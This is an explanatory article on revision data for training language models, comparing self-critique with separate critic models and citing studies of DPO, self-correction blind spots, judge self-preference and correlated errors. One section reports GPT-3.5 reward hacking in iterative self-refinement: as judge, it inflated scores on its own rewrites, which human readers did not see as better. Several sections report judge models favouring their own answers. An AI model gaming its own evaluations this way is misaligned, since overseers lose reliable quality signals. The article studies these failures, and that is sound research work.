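# Self-critique or a separate critic: which gives better revision data for training language models?

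## What is revision data, and which models can supply the critique?

Revision data is training material made from improved versions of a language model's answers. One model, the generator, answers a prompt. A critic then describes what is wrong with the answer, a reviser rewrites it to address the criticism, and developers train a model, usually the generator itself, on the rewritten text. The best-known pipeline is Constitutional AI, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2022, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. The critic can also be a separate model, such as a smaller one, a larger one, or one with extra training in criticism.

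Most preference training works by selection: a model writes two answers, and a person or another model picks the better one. Revising an answer in response to a critique can produce one that the generator would rarely or never have sampled on its own. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) compare selection to Darwinian evolution, which can only favour traits already present in a population, and revision to Lamarckian evolution, in which an individual adapts during its life and passes the change on. The critique guides what the revision changes, so a poor critic can spoil the data even if the rest of the pipeline is good.

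### One answer through the pipeline

Take an invented prompt, x: "A box holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 7 pens. How many does she have left?" The generator G answers that 3 boxes hold 36 pens and that 36 minus 7 is 31. Call this original answer y0. The critic C reads the prompt and the answer and writes a critique, c: "The total of 36 is right, but the subtraction is wrong. 36 minus 7 is 29." The reviser R reads all three texts and writes y1, which keeps the multiplication and ends in 29. In symbols:

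y0 = G(x)

c = C(x, y0)

y1 = R(x, y0, c)

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, set out the pipeline in almost exactly this form.

A filter then decides which revisions enter the training set. For the pens example, comparing the revision with the known answer is enough. For a computer program, developers can run unit tests, which check that the code gives the right output for given inputs. An essay has no answer key, so a judge, meaning a model that scores or ranks answers, has to compare y1 with y0. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) covers creative writing and research reports. Its judge received the instruction and the two answers in random order, but not the critique, so a plausible-sounding critique could not sway the verdict. The researchers dropped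 every case in which the judge preferred the original or called a tie. Some studies keep every revision without filtering.

Both common training methods then leave out the critique. The model is given only x and learns to write something like y1 without going through y0 and c.

Some pipelines revise answers without a written critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI study, distinguishes conditional refinement, in which the reviser reads a critique, from direct refinement, in which it sees only the question and the answer. In one example of conditional refinement, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and after a critique that the setting is a video game, the revised summary places the kingdom in Minecraft. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (September 2026), the model rewrites its own answer while reading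 a reference answer instead of a critique, and a verifier admits only correct rewrites to the training set.

### Two ways to train on the result

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on y1, adjusting its weights so that, given x, each successive word of y1 becomes more probable. It doesn't use the original answer, so the model gets no explicit signal that 31 was wrong.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the pair, with y1 as the preferred answer and y0 as the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model and, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out, no fresh answers from the model during fine-tuning. Developers freeze a copy of the model before training starts and then minimise, over all pairs, the quantity

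loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y1|x) / πref(y1|x) ) − log( π(y0|x) / πref(y0|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives answer y, πref is the same probability under the frozen copy, β is a constant that scales the comparison, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when y1 gains probability relative to y0, with both measured against the frozen copy.

DPO measures only how the likelihood of the preferred answer, y1, changes relative to that of the rejected answer, y0. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that DPO can therefore succeed by raising y1 and lowering y0, by raising both, or by lowering both as long as y0 falls further. To control this, the paper introduces variants that fix the direction in which each likelihood moves. One of these, APO-zero, always raises the likelihood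 of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

Their experiments show that how useful revision data appears can depend heavily on the training method. They had GPT-4 Turbo revise answers by the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct to about 32,000 prompts, then trained the smaller model on the results. On the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, the best checkpoint gained 0.65 percentage points from supervised fine-tuning, 0.55 from DPO and 7.65 from APO-zero. Testing only DPO on this version would have made the revisions look nearly worthless. On the August version, the gains were 2.70, 5.05 and 5.95, a much smaller gap between methods.

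CH-Wang and colleagues found a similar split with human critics. Annotators marked the passages they disliked in 277 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave their reasons, and the same model then rewrote its answers. Fine-tuning on the finished revisions barely changed the model's Elo rating, a score computed from head-to-head comparisons, which went from 1383 to 1377 in human judgments. Further training on pairs of original and revised answers, with another of the APO variants, raised it to 1612. The set was tiny and the error margins were wide, but the direction is clear enough. Unlike the revised answers alone, the pairs show the model what to stop doing.

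That advantage depends on y1 staying close to y0. Preference training reinforces every difference between the two answers, including differences in tone or layout unrelated to quality. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues replaced the revision with an answer that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, DPO lowered the best June score by 5 points, while supervised fine-tuning on the same GPT-4 Turbo answers raised it by 2.45.

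### The possible critics

In self-critique, the critic and the generator have the same weights. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to answer, criticise and refine, so they expected that any mistake it could recognise as a critic was also within its knowledge as a generator. A separate critic has different weights and may be weaker than the generator, about equally able, or stronger. Yang and colleagues used a weaker critic, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), for a generator with 32 billion. Kim and colleagues tried a stronger one, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120B, for Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B.

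A trained critic has had extra training in writing critiques. Kim and colleagues started theirs from a copy of Qwen3-8B, which was also the generator. Training changed the copy's weights, making it a separate critic, though still closely related to the generator. A trained critic can be weaker or stronger than the generator, because "trained" describes only the critic's history.

The relative ability of a generator and a critic is hard to measure. Researchers usually compare models by parameter count or by scores on problem-solving tests, neither of which directly measures skill at critique. On summaries, Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from poor ones than at stating what was wrong with the poor ones, and they saw no sign of this gap closing in larger models. Relative ability can also change during training. If the generator improves over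 several rounds while the critic stays frozen, a critic that began as its equal ends up weaker.

### Critic, reviser and filter are separate choices

In the simplest pipeline, one model fills all the roles. When researchers add a second, stronger model, they often give it more than one role, and then the result cannot be credited to the critique. For example, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo both decide what to improve and write the improvement, with no separate critique in between, so the winning answers contain the stronger model's knowledge and phrasing as well as its diagnosis. The experiment is good evidence for revision by a stronger model, but little evidence of what the same model would achieve as a critic whose advice the generator had to carry out itself.

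A strong judge can distort the comparison in the same way. If a study pairs self-critique with a lenient filter and a separate critic with a strict one, the separate critic's training set will probably be cleaner even if the critiques are equally good.

A critic can do the reviser's job even when the two roles are formally separate. The critique of the pen problem states the correct result, 29, so the reviser only has to copy it. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* that when they gave critics the solution, smaller models tended to leak it. They therefore gave the critics no solution in their main comparison. A critic that can solve the problem itself may still give the answer away, and a stronger critic can do so more often.

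Cleaner designs change one role at a time. Yang and colleagues write P(G, C, R) for a pipeline's generator, critic and reviser and vary a single entry, so that P(32B, 0.6B, 32B) differs from P(32B, 32B, 32B) only in its critic. They score the revised answers but don't train on them. Kim and colleagues also vary only the critic, and they do train on the resulting pairs. All their critics comment on answers to the same pool of prompts, Qwen3-8B always revises its own answer, the same judge applies the same rule, and each training run gets the same number of pairs. Because the generator is also the reviser, y1 is on-policy, which means that it comes from the current version of the model being trained.

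### Repairs and damage

For answers that are simply right or wrong, a revision round can change accuracy in only two ways. It repairs some wrong answers and damages some right ones. With both expressed as shares of all answers,

accuracy after = accuracy before + repairs − damage.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is bookkeeping and assumes nothing about how models behave. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had Llama-3.1-8B reconsider its answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model repaired 381 answers and damaged 44, which raised its accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0%, but those 44 were nearly a fifth of the answers it had right at the start. On a set of yes/no reading questions, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B repaired 122 answers and damaged 159, so its accuracy fell. Zhang measured only the revised answers and trained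 no model on them.

A critic can look better or worse than another depending on what happens after revision. Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right, and two critics, A and B, each comment on all 100.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 60 | 60 |
| Repairs | 10 | 8 |
| Damage | 6 | 1 |
| Right after revision | 64 | 67 |
| Examples left if a filter keeps only true repairs | 10 | 8 |

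If every revision goes into the training set, B is the better critic because 67 of its examples are right, compared with 64 of A's. A filter that keeps only true repairs removes all the damaged answers, and A then supplies more data, with 10 examples to B's 8. Without the filter, the totals understate the harm to DPO, because each damaged answer becomes a pair that teaches the model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. A produces six of these pairs and B produces one.

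The filter's exact rule also matters. A filter that checks only whether y1 is correct would pass 64 of A's revisions and 67 of B's, most of them rewrites of answers that were already right. These examples may be harmless for supervised fine-tuning, but a model would learn little about correctness from them as preference pairs. A judge model, unlike an answer key, also makes mistakes, so it will pass some revisions that made the answer worse.

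Whether revision helps also depends on the generator's starting accuracy. Critic A repairs a quarter of the wrong answers (10 of 40) and damages a tenth of the right ones (6 of 60). If those rates held for a better generator, A would begin to lower accuracy once the generator got more than about 71% right without help. For B, which damages only one right answer in 60, that point would be about 92%. In general, according to Reitich, when 75% of answers are right at the start, revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate among wrong answers is more than 3 times the damage rate among right ones. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times. A critic's tendency to raise false alarms therefore does more harm as generators improve, at least where no filter removes the damaged answers.

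Many papers report only accuracy before and after revision, which hides how many wrong answers the model corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. Reitich works through a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reconsidering them. The model may have corrected none of its 9 errors and made 8 right answers wrong, or corrected all 9 and made 17 wrong. Someone who plans to filter the revisions would have no corrections to keep in the first case and 9 in the second.

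### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An answer can improve after a critique regardless of the critique's content, because the reviser also gets a second look at the problem, a request to do better, and more computation. To separate these effects from that of the content, a study needs several controls. In one, the reviser gets no critique. In another, it gets the same general advice about clarity and correctness for every answer. In a third, it gets a critique of a different answer, which keeps the critic's style and tone but is unrelated to the text being revised. Kim and colleagues ran all three controls on their trained critic, and the critique written for the answer being revised did best.

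A fresh attempt is a useful addition to the list. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small models on programming tasks, again without training on the results. With up to eight retries, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that saw its failed program and the test output solved 12.2 percentage points more tasks than it did with a single try. The same model did another 6.1 points better when it was given only the original prompt again for the same number of retries. Verma attributes this to anchoring, meaning that the model tended to reproduce its failed program almost unchanged when it could see it. Cupiał and colleagues make a related comparison on olympiad mathematics, where up to ten attempts without feedback raised accuracy by 20.7 points and attempts with self-written feedback raised it by 24.7. Repetition alone therefore accounts for most of the apparent benefit of self-critique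 there.

A low training loss does not by itself show that a model has benefited from the content of criticism. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) describes an attempt to build lessons from past coding errors into small sets of added weights. Training loss on the error material fell to 0.002, but the content of the criticism brought no demonstrable advantage when the added weights were compared with placebo versions.

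A comparison of critics should also use the same prompts, reviser, filter and number of training examples for each critic. Kim and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs at random from the approved revisions of each 3,000-prompt pool, regardless of how many revisions the judge had approved. Fixing the number of pairs isolates their quality, but it doesn't credit a critic for producing more of them. In the invented case above, cutting both sets to eight examples would remove A's only advantage. A developer with a limited number of prompts would instead want a test that fixes the number of prompts and keeps every approved revision.

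## Does a model go easy on its own mistakes?

A model critiquing its own output can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it. For example, a model that consistently calculates 36 minus 7 as 31 will approve that answer whoever wrote it. This favours a separate critic, since the missing knowledge has to come from outside the model. A model can also miss an error because it fails to apply knowledge it already has to its own text, in which case a different prompt may be enough to bring that knowledge out.

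Researchers have studied unused knowledge mainly by measuring corrections, ratings and revised answers. None of these experiments trained a generator on the revisions.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them or because they fail to apply it to their own output. It places the same error either in the model's turn, as if the model had just written it, or in the user's message. The model continues from the error in the first case and replies to it in the second. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. The model stopped without correcting the error in its own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message. It therefore had the knowledge to correct the error in both cases.

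The size of the gap, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

where accuracy means the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%.

Tsui tested 14 open-weight models on three sets of problems. The easiest set has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. Another has 1,313 school mathematics problems, each with a reasoning mistake inserted by GPT-4.1. The hardest has 448 problems with real mistakes by language models. None of the models was running as a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

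| Right final answers, average of 14 models | Error in the model's turn | The same, with "Wait" added | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics, planted errors | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder mathematics, real model errors | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The middle column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

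The size of the blind spot varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from 65.2% of the user's errors in school mathematics but only 1.9% of its own, while Llama 4 Scout corrected nearly all of its own trivial errors. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning, reached the right answer after an error in its own turn 84.3% of the time with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off. The weights are the same in both modes, which is strong evidence that the model has knowledge it doesn't use when reasoning is off. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide to newer generators that reason before they answer.

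The figure is also limited as evidence about revision data because neither condition asks the model to check anything. In addition, the model can end its response after an error in its own turn, whereas a user's message calls for a reply. A pipeline that makes revision data explicitly asks for a critique, so deliberate self-critique should do better than the own-turn condition. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role label from the effect of position in the conversation.

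The other limit is that every item contains an error, so the benchmark can measure how often a model corrects wrong answers but not how often it abandons right ones. "Wait" strongly hints that something is wrong, so it may also lead a model to change right answers. The risk is real, since in Zhang's results Llama-3.1-70B spoiled more reading answers than it corrected when asked to reconsider.

### Errors the models made themselves

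Planted errors are convenient because most models know enough to correct them. A generator's own errors are a harder test, since it made them with all the knowledge it had. Tsui collected mathematical and factual errors from three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models had corrected none of these errors in their original answers, so their own-turn accuracy was zero by definition. When the errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Without the two sets of olympiad-level problems, the range for the main mathematics collection rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

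Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the errors that the models knew enough to catch. An uncorrected error doesn't prove that a model lacked the relevant knowledge, because it might have failed to use that knowledge in both positions. The corrected errors are slightly ambiguous too, because replying to the user gives the model a second attempt at the problem, and some of those attempts would probably have succeeded even if the model had never seen the mistake.

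The contrast with the planted errors is still large. Moving a planted error into the user's message corrected most answers, while moving a natural one corrected roughly one in ten or fewer. At least for small models, changing the attribution does little to fix the natural mistakes that a self-critique pipeline would have to catch.

### Why should it matter whose turn it is?

Tsui's explanation is that models are trained on ordinary instruction datasets, which consist of polished answers and seldom show a mistake being corrected. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". The median example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models.

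In support of this account, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76.0% and raised its accuracy after its own school mathematics errors from 1.9% to 36.3%. Part of the drop in the blind spot came from lower accuracy on the user's errors, which fell from 65.2% to 55.6% and so shrank the ratio. But accuracy rose much more on the model's own errors than it fell on the user's.

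Tsui also examined the internal activity of two models, one Llama and one Qwen, and found a pattern that tracks whether text is in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting the Llama model's activity towards the "user" side raised its accuracy on its own school mathematics errors from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

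Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical theory instead. Write h_t for the model's internal state after word t, which is a long list of numbers. A matrix J_t describes how a small change in the previous state alters this one. Multiplying these matrices over a stretch of T words gives

F_T = J_1 × J_2 × … × J_T

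which describes what becomes of an early disturbance by the end of the text. The spectral radius of F_T, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, disturbances die out when the matrix acts repeatedly. If it is above 1, some of them grow. The central theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. The intuition is that a persistent error bends the model's later expectations until the error no longer looks out of place.

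The reported measurements fit the theorem. Two conventionally fine-tuned models had estimated values of 1.31 and 1.22, with blind spots above 60%. Two reasoning models had estimated values of 0.81 and 0.74, with blind spots below 10%.

The assumptions are harder to accept. The theory requires each word's state to equal the previous word's state plus an adjustment. This is at best a simplification of a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, where each layer adds to the state at the same word position and later words draw on earlier ones through attention. The theory also requires a limit on how strongly one state can affect the next, and an unrepeated largest eigenvalue.

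The proof also treats a user's error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state. In the experiment, Tsui inserted both errors as fixed text and changed only the role label around them, and the theory does not include role labels.

Its treatment of "Wait" has a similar gap. According to the theory, a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Where the theory predicts a blind spot, ρ is at least 1, so this threshold is zero or negative and any word would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous there, and their calculation for "Wait" uses ρ = 0.95, a value at which the model should have no blind spot. The main results also give an average blind spot of 64.5% before any correction, but the four text models' separate figures average about 36%. The theory is best taken as a conjecture.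 Tsui's less ambitious account has some experimental support, because changing the training data did change the behaviour.

### Larger models criticise better and are harder to criticise

In 2022, before the term "blind spot" was used for this problem, Saunders and colleagues asked whether a model could be expected to find flaws in its own answers, since a model that understood a flaw might have avoided it. They were optimistic because recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it, just as checking a solution to a puzzle is often easier than finding one.

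In a comparison of five models of increasing ability, each asked to summarise a particular aspect of a text, the better models' summaries were harder to criticise, partly because they contained fewer mistakes. Human labellers found fault with more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and fewer than 70% of the strongest models'. The remaining flaws were also subtler. Even when a labeller had found a flaw, critiques of the stronger models' summaries were less likely to be helpful. This is to be expected, because a model that gets better at detecting a type of error tends to stop making it, which leaves the errors it is worst at detecting.

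Even so, people judged the larger models' self-critiques helpful more often, so skill at criticism had grown faster than the difficulty of the answers. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks with known solutions, such as adding six-digit numbers or putting words in alphabetical order. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and they didn't know whether it would survive reinforcement learning, which has since become a standard part of training. Their training set also contained more critiques of large models' answers than of small models', although they thought this had minimal effect.

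Self-written critiques led to better revised summaries only in the larger models. Even in those models, they beat a plain request to improve the summary only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it scored as most helpful. Sampling several plain rewrites and picking the best appeared to work better still.

### When the critic also chooses which revisions to keep

In some pipelines, the model that writes the critiques also acts as the filter. This may introduce another bias, self-preference, in which a model rates its own text above equally good text by others. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that rates its own answers highly may be right. Recent studies address this by using an outside measure of quality.

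In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had human raters and nine models score the same 5,364 answers, all written by those nine models. They used a regression to estimate how each judge's scores related to the human ones, allowing for judges that are strict or lenient with every model. Self-preference is the extra score a judge still gives its own answers. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, which is small but enough to swap the ranking of two closely matched models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B's was negative, especially on faithfulness to the source text. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of judges from other model families.

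*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of cases, while the outside judges preferred them in 54.5%. Without that reference, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers less often than Qwen did.

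In the same study, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the outside judges did. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the gap was 2.1 points. But much of the small model's gap may come from poor judging rather than favouritism. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers half the time. If the outside judges choose those answers only 5% of the time, the random judge's measured self-preference is 45 points.

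Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided most of this problem by comparing only answers of nearly equal quality. Two strong judge models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 prompts. The researchers then paired answers whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models judged pairs that included its own answer, and a choice counted only if the model made it in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

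Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. A bias near zero can also come from inconsistent choices. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct picked its own answer in 0.7% of pairs and the designated outside answer also in 0.7%, because it rarely made the same choice when the order of the answers changed.

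The baseline covers every pair of outside answers, with each of the two as the designated choice, so on the full set it equals half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This corrects for a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first, but not for a preference for a particular style. A model that writes short answers and prefers them will appear to favour itself, even if it would rate short answers from any other source just as highly.

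Models seem to favor their own answers partly because they prefer the style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the excess for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Changing the judging task also helps. Yang, Hu and colleagues had the judge compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of these criteria. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models with marked biases.

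Self-preference can distort revision data more when different models write the original answer and the revision. When the generator revises its own work, both answers are its own, so a bias towards its own style gives neither much advantage. When another model writes the revision, a generator acting as the filter might wrongly keep its original, and a reviser acting as the filter might wrongly approve its own rewrite. Using a judge from the same family as either model does not reliably solve this, since some judges also favour models from their own family.

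### A shared history inflates the scores

Self-preference studies compare finished answers by different models, but Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested a setup closer to a revision pipeline in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, it gave feedback and a score as the judge and rewrote the essay as the author. Three human readers scored each version using the same marking guide, without seeing the exchange that produced it.

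The judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores climbed and stayed high, while the readers saw little improvement and rated the last versions lower. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. A developer who filtered revisions by the judge's scores would have added many with no real improvement to the training set. With GPT-4 in both roles, the gap was smaller, and the readers' scores rose in the later rounds.

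In a control run by Pan and colleagues, another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay alone and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The weights were the same, so the inflation came mostly from the history that author and judge shared. This is a narrower cause than the one Pan and colleagues suspected, which was that author and judge, being the same model, were exploiting the same misreadings of the marking guide. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones also shrank, and was no longer statistically significant, when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. With only 23 essays in each condition, though, the study could have missed a modest gap. It never paired two different models, so it gives no estimate of what a second model would have added.

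### How much of the problem does a fresh context remove?

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how context affects models' ratings of their own code. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests determined which patches worked. When a model rated patches in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message, a working patch had a 0.99 chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. That chance fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn. The models had raised their ratings mainly for faulty patches.

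Stating who had written the code made hardly any difference. Position in the conversation did not matter by itself either, since the figure stayed at 0.99 when another model's patches were placed in the rater's own turn. This seems to conflict with Tsui, whose models overlooked errors planted in their own turn even though they had not written them. The most likely reason is that Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating. A model that has been told to check appears to go easy only on text that it wrote itself, and only while that text remains in its own turn.

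In the original conversation, a model misranks 8 to 11 of every 100 pairs of good and bad patches, compared with about 1 in a new conversation. A second model could hardly do better on this task. Prompting the same model in a new conversation gives most of the apparent benefit of an independent reviewer. However, a reviser needs a critique that locates the fault, not just a rating. A model can detect that a patch is faulty without being able to identify where, as Saunders and colleagues found with summaries.

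If a model critiques its own answer in the original conversation while a separate critic sees a clean copy of the answer, any benefit from the clean copy will be wrongly attributed to using a separate critic. A fair test gives both critics a clean copy.

A new prompt cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. The models in the patch test could evidently already tell good code from bad. In Tsui's test of natural errors, the small models left about nine in ten of their mistakes uncorrected, even when the mistakes appeared to be a user's. The case for a second model depends on errors like these, which the generator still misses after a fresh look. A second model can catch them only if it does not make the same mistakes, and different models often make the same ones.

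## How far do different models share the same blind spots?

An error gets past a critique when the generator makes it and the critic overlooks it. The probability of this is

P(error survives) = P(generator wrong) × P(critic misses the error, given that the generator is wrong)

Choosing a different critic changes only the last factor. Suppose that a generator errs on 20 of 100 items and that a critic overlooks any error it would make itself. The generator would then miss all 20 of its own errors. A separate critic that errs on 20% of items, independently of the generator, would miss 4 of them. Another critic with the same overall accuracy might err on 60% of the items the generator gets wrong, and it would miss 12.

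For two models with the same error rate p, the share of the generator's errors that the critic would also make is

p + ρ(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. With p = 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is the critic that misses 12. A correlation that sounds moderate can therefore triple the number of missed errors.

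### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and measured how often they picked the same wrong option. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, against a third for random picks among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random picks. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions.

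Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The differences between pairs are more useful for choosing a critic. When both models were wrong, two from the same company gave the same answer 6.6 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture, which was known only for the HuggingFace models, added 7.6 points. By the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often on Helm. Two strong models from different companies can therefore match more often than two mediocre models from the same company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

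These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often one model is wrong when another is. They matter for a critic that solves the problem itself and objects whenever its answer differs from the generator's. Such a critic misses an error only if it reaches the same wrong answer. In the invented case, if the two models' answers matched on 60% of the 12 shared failures, the critic would miss about 7 errors.

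Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a judge of this kind by grading every model's answers against those of one model. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. In a revision pipeline, such mistakes could lead to harmful revisions of right answers.

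Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a score they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option if each draws at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that have the same accuracies as the original pair and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Correcting for expected agreement matters because two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and the maximum is 1.

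Both measures count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA also accounts for confidence, so a model that gives an option 99% probability differs from one that gives it 51%. But it mixes agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones, so it is a less direct measure of how many errors a critic would miss.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers by 39 models without an answer key. Judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. They also found, across more than 100 open-weight models, that more capable models were more similar to other developers' models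 of comparable ability.

Part of the study involved training, though on labels instead of revisions. In 12 pairs of models, a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers and gained more on tasks where the two differed more. This fits the idea that a second model helps by supplying knowledge the generator lacks.

### A more accurate critic or a more different one?

When error rates differ, the share of items that both models get wrong is

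p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The left-hand term is the overlap that independent models would have, and the other is the extra overlap from correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate the benefit of a more accurate checker from that of a more different one. They gave 15 open-weight models from five families the same true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false one.

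The comparison of model families used probes, simple classifiers that extract a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the rate of shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That rise came from two models that were less accurate than average, each the only one from its family. Without them, the rates were equal.

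Accuracy made a larger difference. When the researchers replaced the models' yes/no outputs with probe verdicts, shared acceptance fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The independent term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. A critic from another family may therefore be no better if it is less accurate. However, the models judged claims that neither had written, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's output.

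Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. This check misses models that are consistently wrong, such as those that accept only the false claim. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs both accepted were false, but the check could establish only 2% to 11%.

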